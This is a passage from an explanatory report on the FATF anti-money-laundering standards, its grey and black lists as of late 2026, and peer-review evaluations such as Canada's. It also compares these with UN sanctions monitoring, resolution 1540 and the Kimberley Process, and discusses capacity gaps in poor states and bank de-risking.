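Both Recommendations are dynamic references, so FATF's requirements change with the Council's sanctions, without a vote by FATF's members.

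Iran is a recent example. After the 2015 nuclear agreement, the Council lifted six earlier resolutions on Iran but kept a procedure for restoring them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started that procedure in August 2025, and the six resolutions applied again from the evening of 27 September, although China and Russia disputed this. A month later, FATF announced that Recommendation 7 covered the restored resolutions. FATF needed to make only minor changes to the references in its documents, and evaluators would check whether countries were applying the restored sanctions.

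This gives the Council a form of enforcement that it lacks on its own. In the 2019 debate, India's representative complained that public reports on the implementation of sanctions had not been updated for more than a decade. FATF's reviewers examine each country's sanctions law in turn, and a bad review can put the country on a public list.

Brazil had been slow to meet the FATF standards on terrorist financing, and FATF had publicly criticized its laws for several years. Two weeks before the Security Council adopted resolution 2462, Brazil passed a law to put Council sanctions into effect immediately. Its ambassador told the Council that this brought the country into line with the FATF standards. The Council had required most of the asset freezes covered by the law for well over a decade, so pressure from FATF probably explains the timing better than the UN duty does.

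Billingslea told the Council that only about half the countries FATF had assessed had the necessary sanctions laws, and that less than a fifth applied them effectively.

### The two lists in late 2026

FATF stopped adding names to its first blacklist in 2001. In 2009 the G20 asked it to identify problem countries publicly again, and since 2010 it has published two lists, which it updates every February, June and October. One, usually called the grey list, is for states under increased monitoring, which have serious gaps but have agreed to a plan and a timetable for closing them. The black list is for states whose failures are serious enough for FATF to ask all countries to take special measures.

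FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 places in June. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco on 30 October and added none, which leaves 18 on the list.

| List | Places named after the October 2026 update | What FATF asks for |
|---|---|---|
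| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Extra checks and restrictions on financial dealings |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Extra checks in proportion to the risk |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | The listed governments should complete their plans |

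FATF warned that it would consider countermeasures against Myanmar, where criminals run large online fraud operations, if the country did not make more progress by February 2027. It gave Vietnam the same deadline for tangible improvements.

FATF now reviews its own members by the same process, which answers part of the old complaint about fairness. Türkiye and South Africa, both members, have spent time on the grey list, although none of the eighteen places now on it is a member in its own right. Voting for the standards at the UN does not keep a state off the list either. Kuwait voted on the Security Council in 2019 to urge every state to adopt them, and it is now on the grey list.

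### How a grey-listing puts pressure on a government

FATF cannot fine a country or stop its trade. The pressure comes from banks and investors, and starts when financial regulators pass on the new list. In the United States, the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, alerts banks. India's central bank circulated the October changes in November, with a reminder that the lists do not bar legitimate trade, according to Business Standard's *FATF takes four countries off grey list, retains Myanmar on high-risk list* (2026).

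Some countries also write the lists into law. British firms must make extra checks on customers established in any country on the black list, and HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) tells them to take the names from FATF's website. A decision at a FATF meeting in Paris can therefore change what a British bank must do without a new vote in Parliament. Until 30 June 2026 the same rule applied to the grey list.

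Listing then affects banks in the listed country. A bank in Nairobi that wants to pay a supplier in dollars usually needs a correspondent, a larger foreign bank that holds an account for it and moves the money. According to the National Law Review, American banks must consider a foreign country's money-laundering controls when they assess such accounts. If Kenya is on the grey list, a correspondent in New York may ask the Nairobi bank for more documents, delay payments, raise its fees or close the account.

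The law seldom requires such a strong reaction. FATF does not call for extra checks on every customer from a grey-listed country, and American law does not require them. But a large bank can lose far more from one bad customer than it earns from a small foreign bank. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay the United States about $1.9 billion over failures that included letting Mexican drug money through. Cautious banks may therefore do more than FATF asks, which sometimes hurts charities and migrants sending money home.

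Investors may want a higher return for lending to the government or local companies, or may invest elsewhere. Official lenders can add conditions. Pakistan was on the grey list when it agreed a loan programme with the IMF in 2019, and the programme gave the country a deadline for completing its FATF plan.

The listed country's own banks then have a reason to lobby for stricter laws, because their foreign payments cost more and only the government can get the country off the list. The political scientist Julia Morse describes this sequence in her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, and according to the UCLA summary of the book, the lobbying leads to "deep and significant compliance improvements". Parliament passes the laws, FATF sends a team to check them, and FATF removes the country from the list at its next meeting.

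The sequence depends on a country having something to lose. Iran and North Korea were already largely cut off from international banking by other sanctions, and years of countermeasures have not made either comply. In October 2026 FATF was still calling on Iran to criminalize terrorist financing to FATF's standard and to set up a system of financial sanctions, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

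### Does listing work through markets?

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, tested this explanation on the lists that FATF has published since 2010, measuring legal change by whether a country made terrorist financing a crime. She found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with such laws, and that international banks moved resources away from listed states. She argues that listing works when investors trust the organization that makes the list and the listed countries are competing for capital.

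In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was grey-listed. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Because a country can be grey-listed during a war or debt crisis that would have driven investors away anyway, they used a machine-learning method to choose which other influences on investment to control for.

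That is a very large effect, and there are reasons to doubt its size. Many developing countries receive less foreign capital than that in an ordinary year. The paper's separate estimates of the loss for three kinds of investment were 3.0 per cent of GDP for foreign direct investment, 2.9 for shares and bonds, and 3.6 for other flows, mainly loans and deposits. These add up to 9.5 per cent, not 7.6, which shows how imprecise the figures are. Grey-listings are fairly rare, so a few unusual countries can change the average a lot. And if the controls missed part of a crisis, its effects would be counted as effects of the listing.

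In their working paper *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) report results that, like some earlier research, cast doubt on whether market pressure gives the lists their influence. They offer only preliminary ideas about what else might explain that influence.

Grey-listing could lead a government to pass new laws for several reasons. A listed government has already agreed to a plan with deadlines, so new laws would follow even if no investor noticed. Officials may resent seeing their country named beside Yemen and Syria. They may also fear how banks will react and change the law before banks do anything. A study of capital flows would then find little effect, even though the threat of market pressure had worked.

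The evidence that listed countries change their laws is therefore stronger than the evidence about why they do. Morse's result on legislation could hold even if Case-Ruchala and Nance are right about investors. The IMF estimate suggests that listing can be expensive, but 7.6 per cent is not a reliable figure for any particular country.

### What the UN endorsement added

The order of events suggests that the UN came late. By July 2005, when the Security Council first urged states to follow the standards, FATF had listed 23 jurisdictions, and most of them had changed their laws. The IMF and the World Bank had adopted the standards, and nearly all the regional bodies existed. By 2019, when the Council repeated the call, more than 190 jurisdictions had committed to the standards, by Billingslea's count.

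The Security Council has never ordered all states to make banks identify the real owners of a company or report suspicious transactions in general. Those rules spread across the world anyway, which is hard to explain if UN authority was the main reason governments adopted the FATF standards.

The effect of the Council's endorsement is much harder to measure than the effect of a listing. FATF lists only some countries, so researchers can compare them with the rest. The Council urged every state on the same day, which left no comparison group.

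Billingslea told the Council that FATF had encouraged more than 50 countries to pass new laws against terrorist financing. He had an interest in saying so, but the number fits the rest of the record. The Council's Resolution 1373 had required every state to have such a law since 2001, so many of those countries had probably been breaching the resolution until FATF pressed them. FATF's reviews and lists gave governments a reason to comply.

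The Council's binding decisions therefore seem to have contributed more than its endorsements. They gave FATF's demands on terrorist financing and sanctions a legal basis that its demands on ordinary money laundering mostly lack. A minister can tell a reluctant parliament that the country is legally bound to pass a law, not just that FATF wants it. The endorsements may have made the standards easier to accept in countries that resented the blacklist, but neither the timing nor the evidence on listing suggests that they mattered much.

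FATF's members suspended Russia in February 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine. Russia can no longer take part in FATF's decisions, but it can still veto any new Security Council resolution that endorses them. Such a veto would probably do FATF little harm, since banks and reviewers would go on using the Recommendations without a new resolution.

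## Peer review and mutual evaluation

FATF relies largely on reviews by officials from other governments to decide which countries to grey-list. This is peer review, in which states examine one another's conduct against a standard they have all accepted.

Peer review is one of several ways to check on a government. In self-reporting, a government describes its own conduct, as every UN member did in its first report on resolution 1373. In an inspection, an organization's own staff check the facts, usually with a legal right of access. IAEA inspectors, for example, can enter a declared nuclear site and measure the material there. In adjudication, a court decides whether a state has broken the law, and its ruling binds that state. A peer review ends in a non-binding opinion, written by reviewers who know that foreign experts will later review their own country.

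### How FATF evaluates a country

FATF grades a country's technical compliance separately from its effectiveness, according to its *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* (2022). Technical compliance means that the country has the laws, regulations and institutions that the forty Recommendations require. Effectiveness means that these work in practice, which assessors judge against eleven goals called immediate outcomes. A country that makes money laundering a crime but never convicts anyone can get a good grade for its law and a poor one for its results. FATF began grading effectiveness separately when it adopted its 2013 method.

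FATF (2022) published its evaluation procedures before the current round began. At least seven months before the visit, FATF's president normally confirms a team of five or six experts. Most come from member governments, and the team needs specialists in law, finance and policing. They take a training course, declare any conflicts of interest and keep what they learn in the evaluation confidential. A member that supplies too few assessors over the round may have to pay FATF what the missing assessors would have cost.

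The country must prove that it meets the standard. It submits its laws and evidence of how it applies them. The team checks the laws against each Recommendation and chooses the highest-risk areas for closer study. If the government misses its deadlines, the team can write the report from the information it has.

During the visit, the assessors question police, prosecutors, regulators, banks and other businesses. The host government gives them an office and must protect their meetings from listening devices.

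The team then writes two drafts, and the government can comment on them. Reviewers from countries with nobody on the team check whether the grades are consistent with FATF's earlier decisions. The assessors and the government meet to settle what disagreements they can, and the main ones that remain go to the plenary, the meeting of all FATF members. The plenary debates and adopts the report, which then goes through another quality check before publication.

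Each Recommendation is graded compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, and each outcome is graded high, substantial, moderate or low. A moderate grade means the country achieves the goal only to some extent and needs major improvements (Legal 500, *A Passing Grade With Homework*, 2026).

Countries with good grades go into regular follow-up and those with weaker grades into enhanced follow-up. The weakest go to the group that reviews candidates for the public lists, according to Mothership's *S'pore improves on processes to counter financial crime since last review* (2026).

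### What changed in 2024

The current round began in 2024 and should take six years, whereas earlier rounds averaged ten. Each country now receives a list of priority actions with a three-year deadline. Countries that miss the deadline will automatically face further measures, which may include public criticism (FATF, 2022).

Follow-up also now covers more than technical compliance. That was previously its main focus, FATF's president told ACAMS, an association of anti-financial-crime professionals. A government could therefore improve its record between evaluations by amending its laws. Canada did this after a poor evaluation in 2016. In October 2021, FATF raised several of Canada's grades, including one from non-compliant to compliant (FATF 2021), but Canada's effectiveness grades stayed the same until the next full evaluation.

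Assessors now also give more weight to a country's largest risks, so easy convictions in low-risk areas should count for less. Latvia received the first visit under the new method in November 2024, according to eucrim (2026). Two years later the plenary agreed to tailor assessments for countries with little administrative capacity, The Tribune reported.

### Canada's 2026 evaluation

Canada's latest evaluation took 14 months, according to CityNews' *Canada can do more to prosecute sophisticated money laundering cases* (2026). FATF and its Asia/Pacific regional body carried it out. In November 2025 the assessors spent three weeks in Canada and held more than 80 sessions with about 700 people. They wrote a 400-page report, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bilan du Canada en matière de lutte contre le blanchiment de capitaux* (2026). The plenary adopted it in June 2026, and FATF published it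 on 29 September after the quality check.

On technical compliance, Canada was partially compliant on four Recommendations and non-compliant on none. In 2016 it had been partially compliant on six and non-compliant on five. The table shows its effectiveness grades from FATF (2026) beside Singapore's from the same year.

| Outcome | Canada | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understanding risks and coordinating policy | Substantial | Substantial |
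| 2. International cooperation | Substantial | Substantial |
| 3. Supervision of banks and virtual-asset firms | Moderate | Substantial |
| 4. Supervision of other businesses, such as estate agents | Moderate | Substantial |
| 5. Knowing who really owns companies and trusts | Moderate | Moderate |
| 6. Use of financial intelligence | Substantial | Substantial |
| 7. Investigating and prosecuting money laundering | Moderate | Moderate |
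| 8. Recovering criminal assets | Moderate | Substantial |
| 9. Investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing | Substantial | Substantial |
| 10. Stopping terrorists from moving money | Substantial | Moderate |
| 11. Sanctions on financing weapons of mass destruction | Substantial | Moderate |

Outcome 7 shows why FATF grades law and practice separately. The Recommendation on making money laundering a crime was not among the four on which Canada was weak. But prosecutors often drop the laundering charge and seek a conviction for the underlying crime, such as drug trafficking, which carries a heavier penalty. As a result, few cases end in a laundering conviction, and professional launderers, who may have committed no other crime, are hard to punish.

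Canada went into regular follow-up, a better result than the enhanced follow-up of 2016. The finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, welcomed the report and said the government would act on it. FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence unit and anti-money-laundering supervisor, said it would continue to expand its supervision and enforcement. The government had already introduced legislation to create a body to fight financial crime, so the published report cannot have prompted that legislation, though the coming evaluation may have contributed.

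Canada has about three years to fix the main problems, some of which are difficult. The assessors criticized the exclusion of lawyers from the federal anti-money-laundering law, although law societies regulate them. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down an attempt to apply that law to lawyers, partly to protect clients' confidentiality. FATF can lower Canada's grade over this but cannot change its constitution. The provinces also run many of the company registers, so the federal government cannot fix the ownership rules alone.

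In its own evaluation, published on 1 December 2026, the United States scored high or substantial on nine of the eleven outcomes, against six for Canada, but was compliant or largely compliant on only 30 Recommendations, against Canada's 36. FATF put it in enhanced follow-up, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026), so its good results in practice did not make up for gaps in its law.

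### Counter-terrorism reports and visits

The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee read each government's first report on resolution 1373 and sent back questions, which led to further reports. In 2004 the Council created a permanent staff for the committee, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, which has since visited more than a hundred countries. Experts from other bodies, such as Interpol and FATF's regional groups, often join these visits.

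During a visit, the experts meet officials, examine laws and recommend changes, as FATF's do. But the country has to agree to the visit, the committee gives no public grades, and the findings normally stay confidential unless the government consents to their release. The committee's public surveys mostly describe progress by region, so a bank in New York could not use them to decide how risky a particular country is.

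Greenstock told governments that the committee was not a tribunal. It has no agreed definition of terrorism to apply, and it normally decides by consensus, so any Council member can protect an ally. The duties it monitors are also binding, so giving a state a failing grade would mean accusing it of breaking international law. FATF can grade more freely because a bad mark against one of its Recommendations does not imply a breach of international law.

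In 2019 Billingslea welcomed the Council's call for its own monitoring bodies to expose specific cases of non-compliance. The Council still had to ask for this more than 17 years after resolution 1373, which shows how cautious the committee had been.

### The 1540 matrix

Experts working for the resolution 1540 committee fill in a form called the matrix for each country, mainly from the government's own reports and other official sources. The form lists several hundred possible measures against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The experts record whether the country has each one and cite the relevant law.

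A port state with a brokering law can get the same entry in the committee's matrix as a neighbour that has a similar law but no customs officers to enforce it. The committee warns that an entry does not prove full compliance and that the matrix is not a tool for measuring compliance. It mainly uses the matrix to discuss gaps with governments and match those governments with offers of assistance.

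The matrix does not grade countries because the committee would then have to decide which laws are "appropriate" for each one, a choice the resolution left to governments.

In 2013 Croatia and Poland voluntarily reviewed each other's measures under resolution 1540, and a few other countries have since done the same. These reviews let officials compare methods, but a government that expects embarrassing findings can decline to take part.

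### Kimberley review visits

The Kimberley Process comes closest to FATF's method. In October 2003, during its first year of operation, the participating governments agreed on a system of voluntary peer review to supplement their annual reports. A participant invites a team, usually officials from three other governments, one person from the diamond industry and one from the campaign groups. The team follows the diamonds from the mine to the export office and checks whether the paperwork matches the production figures.

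Kimberley's review teams, unlike FATF's, include campaigners and industry, which makes it harder for governments to quietly agree to overlook a problem. But Kimberley visits produce recommendations without grades, so readers cannot easily compare countries, and the scheme's founding document provides for reports to go on a restricted part of its website.

The scheme also allows a special review mission when there are credible signs of serious violations. In 2004 such a mission went to the Republic of the Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for, and the other participants removed the country from the scheme within weeks. Neither UN committee has responded as strongly to a violation. But even a special mission needs the country's consent, and the participants decide on penalties by consensus, which they later failed to reach over Zimbabwe.

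During the original negotiations, campaigners wanted regular independent monitoring of every participant. Several governments objected, citing sovereignty, cost and commercial secrecy, and the negotiators compromised on voluntary review.

### How reliable the ratings are

FATF does not send two independent teams to the same country, so nobody can measure how often two teams would agree. Canada, Singapore and the United States all received criticism over company ownership in 2026, but this is only weak evidence that different teams apply the standard alike, since a shared bias would produce the same result.

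In a 2018 article, Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday examined reports from the previous round and found that the assessors had made little systematic use of data. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, argued the same year that many of FATF's "outcomes" measure activity instead of results. In Canada, for example, federal police used FINTRAC's information in 94 per cent of their money-laundering and related cases, according to The Tribune's *Canada must step up prosecution of complex money laundering cases*. That is a good sign that agencies cooperate, but it does not show that criminals launder less money.

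Pol's criticism is sound, but no government has a reliable figure for how much money criminals launder, so FATF has to judge by things it can observe, such as convictions and confiscated assets. A "substantial" grade is better read as a finding that the system is active and well run than as proof that it reduces crime.

Politics can also affect the plenary, where the country under review argues its case before governments that will need support when their own turn comes. Drafts and debates are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many grades changed under pressure.

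The clearest evidence of lobbying concerns the public lists. In February 2018 China and Saudi Arabia reportedly dropped their objections to grey-listing Pakistan. In 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that his government had helped to keep Pakistan on the list. This suggests that a country's enemies can affect how long it stays listed. It does not prove that the finding was wrong, because Pakistan had gaps in its laws.

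Defenders of the system can point out that reviewers from other countries check the assessments, and that the published reasons for each grade let critics compare cases. The United States, probably FATF's most powerful member, also ended up in enhanced follow-up. That is good evidence against the claim that powerful states decide their own grades, though enhanced follow-up is much milder than grey-listing.

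Governments also prepare for evaluations. Canada published national risk assessments in 2015, 2023 and 2025. A participant in the first assessment wrote, in Insight Threat Intelligence's *The 2025 State of Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing in Canada* (2025), that the short gap between the last two was clearly due to the coming evaluation. This is not necessarily a failure of peer review, since one of its purposes is to prompt such work, and Canada now has a more recent assessment than it would otherwise have had.

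Passing a law to satisfy assessors is more worrying if the government later weakens it. In 2021 the United States passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many companies to tell the government who really owned them. In March 2024 FATF raised the American grade on company ownership from non-compliant to largely compliant. A year later the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, the great majority of those covered.

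The 2026 assessors criticized the exemption. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the United States received the lowest grade, "low", for transparency of ownership. But by the time the assessors' report appeared, FATF's upgrade had been out of date for more than a year and a half.

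## Duties on paper and practice in low-capacity states

The United States has the staff and money to run a register of company owners, but it gave up most of its register because the government no longer wanted it. A poor state can have a similar gap between law and practice because it has only a few lawyers who can draft a bill, or because its police spend their time on armed robbery.

A state may fail to carry out a duty for three different reasons. It may lack capacity, with too few trained people, laboratories, scanners or computers. It may give the duty low priority and assign people who could do the work to problems it considers more urgent, sometimes rightly. Or it may have the means but lack the will to use them, often because somebody powerful benefits when the duty is not carried out.

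A government's response to changed circumstances helps to show why it had not carried out a duty. If it lacked capacity, it should act once it has trained staff and equipment. If the duty had low priority, it should act when neglect brings serious consequences, as Brazil did when it passed its law on Security Council sanctions under pressure from FATF. A government that is unwilling turns down help and accepts the penalties, as Iran has done over FATF's standard on terrorist financing. The test is rough, because many governments have two of these problems at once, and an unwilling government has good reason to claim that it lacks capacity.

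### What states have recorded under resolution 1540

By 2016 the 1540 Committee's experts had recorded, worldwide, 30,632 of the 64,076 possible laws and other measures in its matrix, or 48 per cent, according to the Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016). The review gives the rise since 2011 as "approximately 7 per cent". That could mean seven percentage points or 7 per cent more measures, so the 2011 share was between 41 and 45 per cent.

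The review called full implementation a long-term task. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) still describes it that way and reports that the next review, in 2022, identified significant progress. The Committee has begun updating the matrices for the 2027 review.

In 2016, Western European and similar states had 85 per cent of the possible measures and Eastern European states had 80 per cent. The figure was 41 per cent for Asia-Pacific, 39 per cent for Latin America and the Caribbean, and 28 per cent for Africa.

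Part of Africa's low score probably reflects how little nuclear material many African states have to control, rather than a lack of capacity. The total of 64,076 measures is exactly 332 for each of the UN's 193 members, so the Committee apparently used the same list for every state, including those with no nuclear industry. In a background paper for the review, the 1540 Committee (2016) noted that one region had more than 600 nuclear facilities and another had four, and that states' controls on nuclear materials increased with their use of nuclear energy.

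Coverage was weakest for biological weapons, with 42 per cent of possible measures in place, compared with 51 per cent for nuclear and 50 per cent for chemical weapons. Only 116 states specifically prohibited non-state actors from possessing a biological weapon, while 161 had a legal framework against non-state actors making chemical weapons. The largest gap in the law was in rules for securing, accounting for and transporting biological materials.

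The background paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the Biological Weapons Convention and similar treaties contain fewer binding security rules than the nuclear and chemical ones. By the same reasoning, one would expect weak controls on missiles and other means of delivery, since no global treaty covers them.

The table shows how many states had each kind of trade control in 2011 and in 2016, by the Committee's count.

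| Measure | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border controls | 163, then 178 | 166, then 179 | 167, then 176 |
| Export control law | 116, then 137 | 124, then 130 | 113, then 103 |
| Control list | 79, then 94 | 85, then 108 | 72, then 77 |

In 2016, at least 43 states had a law on nuclear exports but no list that customs officers could use to identify the goods it covered. Across the nuclear field, laws had increased faster than enforcement.

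The Committee described these figures as a steady increase, yet the number of states with biological export laws fell by ten. Ten governments are unlikely to have repealed such laws in five years, so the drop more likely reflects a mistake or a change in how the experts read the laws. The experts had also begun to rely more on public official sources when a government's own reports were thin, so some of the recorded progress may come from better record-keeping.

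Reporting is a clearer sign of how much priority states give these duties. By April 2016 states had sent the Committee 427 reports, 331 of them before 2009 and only 12 in the next two years. Sixty-one states had reported only once, and 17 had not reported, 13 of them in Africa. By November 2025 the number that had never reported was down to eight.

A first report can be short, and Britain had circulated a model, so two decades without a report suggest low priority at least as much as a shortage of staff. A government fighting a civil war may have both problems.

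The number of reports rose again after 2011, when the Committee began visiting states that invited it. Africa's recorded measures also rose by about 10 per cent over those five years, while the Committee worked more closely with African governments and the African Union. This suggests that UN attention helps, but it is unclear which obstacle the visits removed, because visiting experts both give legal advice and raise the subject with ministers.

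### Terrorist-financing laws and their results

In 2019, Billingslea told the Security Council that about half of assessed countries had the laws needed to impose sanctions, and under a fifth applied them effectively. He also said that nearly two-thirds of assessments found that states were not effectively prosecuting terrorist financing.

The Charity & Security Network, an American group that works on behalf of nonprofits, later misreported him as saying in the speech that fewer than 20 per cent of countries had criminalized terrorist financing. His figure was about applying sanctions, and far more countries had made terrorist financing a crime.

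Results do not seem to have improved much. In July 2025 FATF reported that 69 per cent of assessed jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting terrorist financiers. FATF had assessed more countries by then, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one.

The missing laws and the missing prosecutions probably have different causes. Passing a sanctions law takes little capacity, and a small country can copy most of the text from a neighbour. Governments had been required to freeze terrorists' assets since 2001, so lack of capacity is a poor explanation for why a country still had no law in 2019. More than 50 countries passed terrorist-financing laws after FATF pressed them, which also suggests that the laws had been a low priority.

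Prosecuting terrorist financing takes investigators who can trace money and prove what the sender knew, and many poor countries have few of them. Some countries also have few terrorist financiers to prosecute, although FATF's assessors are supposed to take a country's risks into account.

The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee has updated its global surveys of resolutions 1373 and 1624 (*Counter-Terrorism Committee adopts updated Global Surveys*), but the surveys do not grade individual states.

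The committee's staff also recommend technical assistance for the countries they visit. A shared online platform held 861 such recommendations and 28 country assessments, according to a newsletter from the UN Counter-Terrorism Compact (2025), which coordinates UN agencies and their partners. Donors still have to pay for the recommended assistance.

### What implementation asks of Costa Rica

Costa Rica abolished its army in the late 1940s and has no nuclear power stations. In August 2025, 21 years after the Council adopted resolution 1540, a committee of the Organization of American States held a first workshop there to help the government write an action plan for carrying out the resolution. Germany paid for the second workshop, in April 2026, which brought together more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026).

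After the work of writing a plan, the government must still find people to draft laws, license exporters, inspect laboratories and train customs officers. Most of the cost is officials' time, which seldom has its own line in a budget.

The country is exposed mainly through trade, since a smuggler could send weapon parts through its container ports. But the more immediate problem for its customs officers is cocaine hidden among exports. A scanner bought to find cocaine can also find machine parts, though an officer who knows what cocaine looks like may not recognize a centrifuge component.

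Private companies already do some of the checking. The delivery company DHL, which presented its methods at the second workshop, screens shipments, customers and suppliers against UN, American and European Union sanctions lists. It does this everywhere it operates, so a small country benefits without hiring anyone. But the lists contain names, so screening against them will not catch a dangerous item sent by an unlisted company.

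Costa Rica has about five million people and a capable civil service, but in a state as small as Nauru, the same few officials would have to attend such a workshop for several ministries. Resolution 1540 requires only "appropriate" measures, so Nauru could reasonably settle for a criminal law, a contact in the police and an agreement with a larger neighbour on suspicious cargo. Most of the 332 entries in its matrix would still be blank.

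Larger and richer countries have been slow too. By March 2026, six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had passed export-control laws. UNODA's newsletter rightly presents this as considerable progress over the past decade, but the other members could have copied Singapore's law, which had been in force since 2003.

### Matching requests for help with donors

The 1540 Committee passes states' requests for help to possible donors. From 2004 to early 2016, 59 states and two regional organizations asked for help through this system. Only 14 of the requests came in the last five years of that period, eight of them from African states.

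The Committee recorded 45 positive responses to those 14 requests, an average of more than three each, though it called this "still modest". A positive response is only an offer, and the money or training may never follow. Only half of the 16 international organizations registered as providers had answered specific requests. The background paper lists matching requests with providers among the Committee's most difficult tasks, and Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) names it as a key issue in that year's review.

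The rate of failure is unknown because donors often do not report what they do. The Committee's experts kept hearing about aid programmes in countries that had asked for help, but most of these had never been officially reported to the Committee. Some requests were also hard to act on, because African states mostly asked for help with every part of the resolution, and donors can more easily pay for something specific, such as a training course or a laboratory lock.

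States have made few requests through the system. The 1540 Committee received four requests for matching in 2021 and none in 2022, although Madagascar and Sierra Leone asked for support for national events. It received five in 2025, after revising the procedure in November 2024 to make it faster. By then 46 states and 20 organizations were offering help, so a shortage of registered donors does not explain the low numbers. But registering costs nothing, and UN agencies discussing joint projects in March 2026 complained that funding was tight and competitive.

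The UN has capacity problems of its own, some of which come from disagreement among Council members. The Committee is supposed to have nine experts but had six in March 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). A single member can block an activity the experts propose, such as a visit to an African customs service. The United States wants looser supervision and has complained that one member's opposition kept the experts away from regional meetings. Russia insists that the experts work under the Committee's strict direction.

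### Whether a law on paper helps

Defenders of universal duties reply that even an unenforced law is worth having. Prosecutors cannot charge a smuggler for something that is legal, and a donor can train officers to enforce a law more easily than it can persuade a parliament to pass one.

Resolution 1540 offers some support for this. Few states had a law specifically against financing the spread of weapons, but many had a law against terrorist financing that might cover it, and the Committee's experts counted those laws. A duty from one regime thus gave prosecutors a possible tool for enforcing another. The resolution also gave Germany and the Organization of American States a reason to work with Costa Rica, though they did so two decades late.

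Enforcement has lagged behind legislation. The number of terrorist-financing laws grew after 2001, but in 2019 FATF found far fewer effective systems than one would expect if such laws naturally led to prosecutions. The figures for nuclear controls show a similar gap.

Governments can also stop after passing a law, because that satisfies the easiest part of a review. A statute counts in the 1540 matrix whether or not the government enforces it, and Canada raised several of its FATF grades in 2021 by amending its laws.

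The defenders are right that a criminal law is necessary. It is also easy to pass, but much of the work comes afterward. A better measure would compare the cases brought by countries that passed similar laws at about the same time, some of which later received trained investigators and equipment. That comparison is difficult for resolution 1540 because the Committee's records of aid are incomplete.

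### FATF's new rules for listing poor states

In June 2024 FATF (2024) approved new criteria for choosing which countries it reviews for its public lists, citing the limited capacity of the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states. Under the criteria that FATF published that October, a country with bad enough evaluation results gets priority for review if it meets any of these conditions:

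- it is a FATF member;
- the World Bank classes it as high-income, unless it has two or fewer banks;
- its financial sector holds more than $10 billion, measured by broad money, which is roughly cash and bank deposits.

A least developed country does not get priority, even if it meets the $10 billion test, unless FATF agrees that it poses a significant risk. If FATF starts a review, it may give the country two years to make progress first. FATF estimates that the change could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round of evaluations.

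These countries are still evaluated, and FATF or a regional body publishes their grades. A cautious bank in New York can read a bad report and close an account without waiting for FATF to put the country on its grey list.

Whether the relief is wise depends on why a country falls short. If a state lacks trained investigators, grey-listing makes its foreign payments more expensive and does not help it train them. But if the state simply has other priorities, the relief may remove its parliament's main reason to act. FATF cannot easily tell these cases apart, so using the country's risk to the financial system as the test is a sensible compromise. It also leaves FATF's members a lot of discretion, because they decide what counts as a significant risk.

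The new criteria apply only to the new round, so they came too late for Angola, a least developed country that FATF grey-listed in the month it published them, according to the People's Bank of China's *High-Risk Jurisdictions and Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring Published by FATF (October 2024)* (2024). Seven of the 22 places on the June 2026 grey list were least developed countries: Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen. All seven had joined it under the old criteria, so the list does not yet show whether the reform works.

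FATF's president also said that high-income countries with strong financial sectors would have to meet a higher standard, according to ACAMS's *FATF's New President Discusses Priorities, Next Round of Evaluations*. Tom Keatinge, a financial crime specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, wanted the same for the international financial centres that illicit money passes through, according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024). Those centres have the lawyers, regulators and computers that Nauru lacks, so when they fall short, the cause is more likely to be low priority or lack of will than lack of capacity.

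## Lost bank accounts and restricted charities

Even if FATF leaves a poor state off its grey list, it cannot make foreign banks keep accounts open for that state's banks. Since about 2011, large banks have closed many such accounts, and some have turned away money-transfer firms and charities.

FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) defines de-risking as ending or restricting relationships with clients, or whole categories of clients, "to avoid, rather than manage, risk". A bank that drops every money-transfer firm without examining them individually is de-risking, but one that closes a firm's account after finding its controls hopeless is not. Outsiders seldom know which happened, so most figures on lost accounts mix the two.

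### Why a careful bank leaves

A bank gains from keeping a client if the income exceeds the cost of checking the client plus the expected penalty (its size multiplied by its probability). The checks can be cheap. A 2016 study for the British financial regulator estimated that each foreign bank cost £2,300 to £3,300 to take on as a client and £1,400 to £2,000 a year to check after that.

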